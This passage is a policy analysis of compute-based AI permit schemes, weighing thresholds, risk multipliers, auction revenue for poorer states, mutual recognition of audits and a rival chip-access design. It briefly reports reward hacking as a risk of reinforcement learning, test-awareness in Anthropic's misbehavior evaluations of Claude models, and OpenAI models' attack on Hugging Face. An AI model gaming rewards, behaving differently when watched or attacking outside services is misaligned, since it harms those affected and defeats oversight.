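A compute count also misleads if it covers the wrong stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, as 机器之心 reported from Kaplan's data. A limit based on pre-training would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

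A permit that counts only pre-training compute would give developers a reason to train smaller models and put them through more reinforcement learning. Kaplan raised this objection to a different proposal, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace themselves partly by their models' prediction error. Kaplan thinks the shift could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by undesirable means. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He called this result preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

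Christoph's scheme could avoid this distortion by charging for all training compute at the same rate. In his article, he refers to "training runs" without saying which stages they include.

Permits are harder to apply to the compute a model uses after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems when it has more time to work on them, so two users of the same model may get very different capabilities from it. Christoph's permits would treat them the same. Extending the permits to everyday use would cover millions of ordinary requests, most of them harmless, and turn a rule about a few training runs into a charge on the whole industry.

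Compute is still important. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Compute remains scarce for a company as a whole, even if its individual runs are modest. A permit scheme based on a company's total research compute would therefore track its progress better than one based on single runs, though someone would have to separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers.

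### What a lower threshold or a multiplier could fix

Christoph published his proposal ten months before Kaplan's disclosure, and it doesn't discuss algorithmic efficiency. But it leaves room to account for it, because he would combine compute thresholds with "related signals of capability" and lists the definition of a high-stakes run among the problems still to solve.

The simplest response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Limiting the rule to large developers answers much of that objection,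 but it also exempts small developers that will be able to afford dangerous models if costs keep falling.

Ansari cites a recommendation to move the EU's threshold in the opposite direction, up to 10^26. A regulator that wants to watch only the leading models has to raise the threshold as the biggest runs grow, while one that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to lower it. Christoph refers to both "frontier" compute and "high-stakes" runs, but these will increasingly differ, because a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Defences may improve in the meantime, but a model's training compute doesn't measure that.

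The risk multiplier could correct for efficiency among runs that already need permits. Evaluators could require more permits per operation from a developer with unusually good algorithms or heavy use of reinforcement learning. But to offset a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the average multiplier would have to rise sixfold every year. The number of permits would then depend mostly on the evaluators' estimate of capability, and very little on measured compute.

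A multiplier can't help with a run that never enters the scheme. Capability signals would catch some of these runs. A regulator could require permits for all large projects at any company whose previous model passed a certain score, however little compute the next one needed. The choice of signal matters. Kaplan argues that a developer can easily make its prediction error look worse, since customers don't pay for that figure, but can look worse on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying. But an unknown developer has no previous model to test, and a narrow model can be dangerous in one field despite a low overall score. These cases need other rules, so Christoph is right to describe permits as one layer among several.

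Lower thresholds would also worsen the surveillance problem. Christoph warns that monitoring must not become a tool for governments to watch private innovation, but offers no solution. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing out of regulation, partly to protect privacy. If regulators lowered a threshold of 10^26 operations in line with the sixfold estimate, it would reach about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, and many more companies and perhaps some universities would have to report their work.

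More accurate accounting is also more intrusive. A bill for chip-hours keeps most of a project private, but it can't show whether the chips were training a model, testing its safety or serving customers. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose for verifying a slowdown can show this, but their sample entries also include the user, the model and the data behind each workload. Independent auditors could hold those records and pass only totals to the government, though the auditors would still have access to some of the most valuable secrets in the industry.

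## Sharing revenue, audits and rules between states

Christoph wants permits to help countries that have no leading AI company, as well as to make developers safer. He calls these countries "price takers", an economics term for buyers or sellers too small to affect the market price, because they depend on a few other countries for chips and cloud access. Revenue from auctioning permits would fund auditors and other safety work where they are lacking, and coalitions of states would agree on mutual recognition, accepting each other's audits.

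### What countries without leading companies would gain

In the earlier example, a regulator that auctioned all 100 permits at $2 million each would raise $200 million. If fifty countries shared this equally, each would get $4 million, enough to employ 20 specialists for a year at $200,000 each. Ten neighbours could pool their shares, $40 million in total, to run one well-equipped evaluation centre. Christoph doesn't propose such a centre, but it would fit his work at ERIA on AI as a regional public good.

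A real permit price might have to be much higher than $2 million, because a $200 million charge on the whole industry is small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

The income would also be unreliable. If both firms improved until they needed only 80 permits between them, 20 would be left over and the price would fall towards zero. The fund would then shrink because developers had become safer, and countries might have to lay off the auditors they had hired. With a minimum price of $1 million, the 80 permits would still raise $80 million.

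Mutual recognition of audits mainly saves developers money. If five states each demanded their own $3 million evaluation, a developer would pay $15 million, but it would pay only $3 million if the other four accepted the first result. It would also reveal its secrets to one group of auditors instead of five. A price taker would benefit because other states would accept its auditors' work, so a local data centre could host a regulated run without foreign inspectors. Other states will accept those audits only if they trust the auditors, so the fund would have to pay for training first.

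Many of these countries would have few frontier training runs to audit. They would probably have more use for people who can check AI systems in hospitals or welfare offices. That work is closer to Christoph's fellowship project for Globethics, a planned toolkit on AI in public services that sets out when independent review, audit or redress should be mandatory. The toolkit would also give civil society, community representatives and, where relevant, religious groups a formal role in reporting harms and contesting decisions. He wants public agencies and their suppliers to find compliance easier than avoidance, which is also his aim in the permit scheme.

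The project also suggests a limit on mutual recognition, although Christoph doesn't make the connection. An audit of how a company secured a training run should be as valid in Indonesia as in France. But evidence that a welfare system treats people fairly in France is of little use for predicting how it would treat minorities in Indonesia.

Money and recognised auditors would not end a country's dependence on foreign technology, and even a country with excellent auditors could lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the order led to a global shutdown because Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users.

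### Relocation, lenient audits and refusal to share

After its improvements, Firm B in the example pays $120 million for 60 permits. If training in a country outside the coalition added less than $120 million to its other costs, it would save money by leaving. The fund would then fall from $200 million to $80 million even if the permit price stayed the same. The price would probably collapse, though, because only Firm A would be left to buy from a supply of 100 permits.

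Companies can use compute across borders, as Chinese laboratories did when they used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists regulatory arbitrage, or choosing a location for its weaker rules, as one of four factors that encourage states to govern AI jointly. It finds strong benefits from international rules on compute providers and model evaluations, and a permit scheme depends on both.

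Free permits, the usual remedy for relocation in carbon markets, would leave no revenue to share. A coalition could instead require permits for every model that a company sells in its markets, wherever the training took place. B would then save nothing by moving unless it also gave up those customers. But auditors would need access to data centres in a country that hadn't joined.

Members of the coalition could also compete by granting lenient multipliers. Suppose ten states share the revenue equally and keep the price at $2 million per permit. If B's home state gives it a multiplier of 0.8 when it deserves 1.2, B needs 40 permits instead of 60 and saves $40 million. The fund loses the same amount, of which the home state bears only $4 million and the other nine states bear $36 million. Under mutual recognition, those nine have agreed to accept the home state's evaluation.

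A minimum multiplier of 0.8 wouldn't stop this, because the lenient state hasn't gone below it. The coalition would need its own evaluators, or at least the right to repeat a sample of each member's evaluations and stop recognising evaluations from any state that was consistently generous.

The hardest states to persuade may be those that host the leading firms. Suppose A and B are both based in one state. If that state ran the scheme alone, it could keep all $200 million, whereas an equal split among ten states would leave it with $20 million. It might still want partners, because without them B could move abroad and leave it with $80 million. If revenue were its only concern, the state would therefore pay up to $120 million for an agreement that kept B from leaving.

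But the host state would have reason to pay only the countries where B could train. If three of the nine partners had enough electricity and data centres, the host state could offer those three up to $40 million each and the other six nothing. Christoph most wants to help those six, and they would need something else to bargain with, such as access to their markets.

The political signs for coordination are mixed. *The AI regulator's dilemma* contrasts Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for a global AI governance system with the current US administration's preference for lighter regulation and American technological leadership. It also argues that joining a system isn't enough, because developers have to gain more from following its rules than from secretly breaking them.

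Christoph addresses that last condition with audits and penalties. His article doesn't discuss relocation, lenient multipliers or a host state's refusal to share. He comes closest when he warns that reform will be politically harder once frontier capability is more concentrated.

### Starting with the states that are willing

Christoph has also worked on coalitions of states in military security. On 30 July 2026 the European Leadership Network and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) published three reports on how NATO and four partners (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) could prevent and manage crises. The European Leadership Network's profile page for Christoph lists all three under his name, but the network credits them to Rishi Paul and Dongkeun Lee.

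Christoph belonged to the working groups behind two 2026 APLN reports, *Managing cross-theatre escalation* and *State-to-state cooperation between NATO and IP4 member states*. Members of both groups endorsed the reports in a personal capacity. He isn't among the named contributors to a third APLN report from that year, *Institutional cooperation between NATO and IP4*.

All three reports draw on expert discussions held between November 2025 and April 2026, so their findings are informed judgements rather than measurements. The experts saw real scope for preventing crises through regular consultation and shared intelligence, but very little for NATO to help manage a crisis in the Indo-Pacific or for its partners to help manage one in Europe. The war in Ukraine absorbs much of NATO's capacity, governments disagree about the threat from China, and allies are unsure of US strategy.

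The group that studied state-to-state cooperation therefore preferred informal arrangements and "coalitions-of-the-willing" to new institutions. It also thought middle powers could keep supporting global public goods, such as standards, where US support is inconsistent.

That approach suits the audits in Christoph's permit proposal better than the cap on compute. The group recommends, among other things, that states share data on ships that hide their location, and such data remain useful even if some countries stay out. A few willing states could start recognising one another's AI audits in the same way. But a single absent state can undermine a compute cap by hosting the training that the others restrict. This is a reason to begin with audits and add a shared cap later.

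Some of the organisations that could do this already exist. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI Security Institute. LawAI says this implements a 2024 commitment to support such institutes and networks between them. But most countries in the existing network are wealthy, so it doesn't yet help price takers much.

The working group on institutional cooperation found that NATO's Indo-Pacific partners have supplied intelligence for the alliance's reports without having clearance to read the finished versions. A country that lent its auditors to a compute coalition would presumably want to see the results.

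The group on escalation warned that rivals may see defensive cooperation as hostile. One of its examples is the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, which China sees as an attempt to contain it. China could easily see a compute coalition of US allies the same way.

### Chips as the reward for joining

Belfield's rival design instead offers states access to advanced chips as a reason to join. It builds on national rules for frontier training and adds three international institutions. The International AI Agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Secure Chips Agreement would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The third would be a joint project in which the United States and its allies carry out frontier training with companies. The table compares these institutions with Christoph's permits. Christoph doesn't say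 who would have to join his scheme, so the table's entry on membership follows from the incentives above.

| | Who must join | What inspectors verify | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christoph's permits** | States that host frontier firms, and states where those firms could train instead | Compute used and the safeguards behind each multiplier | Auction revenue and recognition of their audits |
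| **International AI Agency** | States with frontier AI developers, at first | Risk assessments, security and data centre use | Common standards, assurance about other states and shared benefits |
| **Secure Chips Agreement** | States that supply advanced chips and states that want to import them | Where the chips are, and whether the importer's regulation meets the agency's standards | Permission to import advanced chips |
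| **Allied joint project** | The United States and its allies | Training at facilities with extensive security controls | A part in training runs that few could afford alone |

Belfield's design deals better with relocation. If a state couldn't import advanced chips without certified regulation, a developer would have few places to move to. This is more plausible because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the chip supply chain, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

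It also leaves less room for lenient evaluations, because the agency could inspect firms and data centres itself. Belfield contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify whole jurisdictions. That approach is closer to mutual recognition and would probably need fewer inspectors, but a state could still favour its own companies between reviews.

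For a poor country, however, permission to import chips is worth little if it can't afford a data centre to put them in. The shared revenue in Christoph's proposal would help it more. Belfield partly addresses this problem by giving the agency a second task, to promote research and share the benefits of AI. The IAEA has a similar dual role, and 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it.

Both designs rely on compute remaining a good guide to capability. Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would make his institutions much less compelling, and Anthropic's disclosures suggest that these have already happened. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. A coalition could combine the two designs by making chip exports conditional on joining the permit scheme. That would limit relocation and still raise money for price takers, but it would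 give the states that control the chips even more power over everyone else.

### The two-to-three-year window

Christoph's window of two to three years, counted from February 2026, would close between early 2028 and early 2029. He argued that export controls, industrial policy and record investment were reshaping the supply of compute, and that the rules adopted in this period would last for a generation.

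Christoph was right that governments would act soon. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

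A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, deterring B from hiding part of its run took a fine of only $200 million, although the EU's fines are for breaches of the AI Act, not missing permits. The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

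The Act may also help regulators learn about accidents. OpenAI reported its models' July attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts. Sharing such reports would be an easy first step for a coalition because it requires neither a cap nor a fund.

The United States has relied on controlling chips and models. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule applies beyond US borders, as a permit scheme would have to, but it targets one rival country and shares no revenue.

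On 12 September, leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that frontier development should slow down, but Palfrey (2026) wrote in *Holding up more voices in this big week* that it was unclear whether anything would change.

None of these measures puts a price on risk or pays for auditors in poorer countries. If the rules of this period do last for a generation, permits have poor prospects, because governments have so far chosen licences, export controls and fines. But at least one measure didn't last long. Anthropic's two models were available again on 1 July, less than three weeks after the Commerce Department's order, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

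Christoph's reason for the deadline is also uncertain. He expects reform to become harder as frontier capability becomes more concentrated, but cheaper training could spread dangerous capabilities to more companies and countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Either trend would be a reason to start early. A few firms and their host states could refuse more easily if capability became concentrated among them. If it spread instead, a coalition would have more parties to bring in each year and would have to keep lowering its compute threshold.
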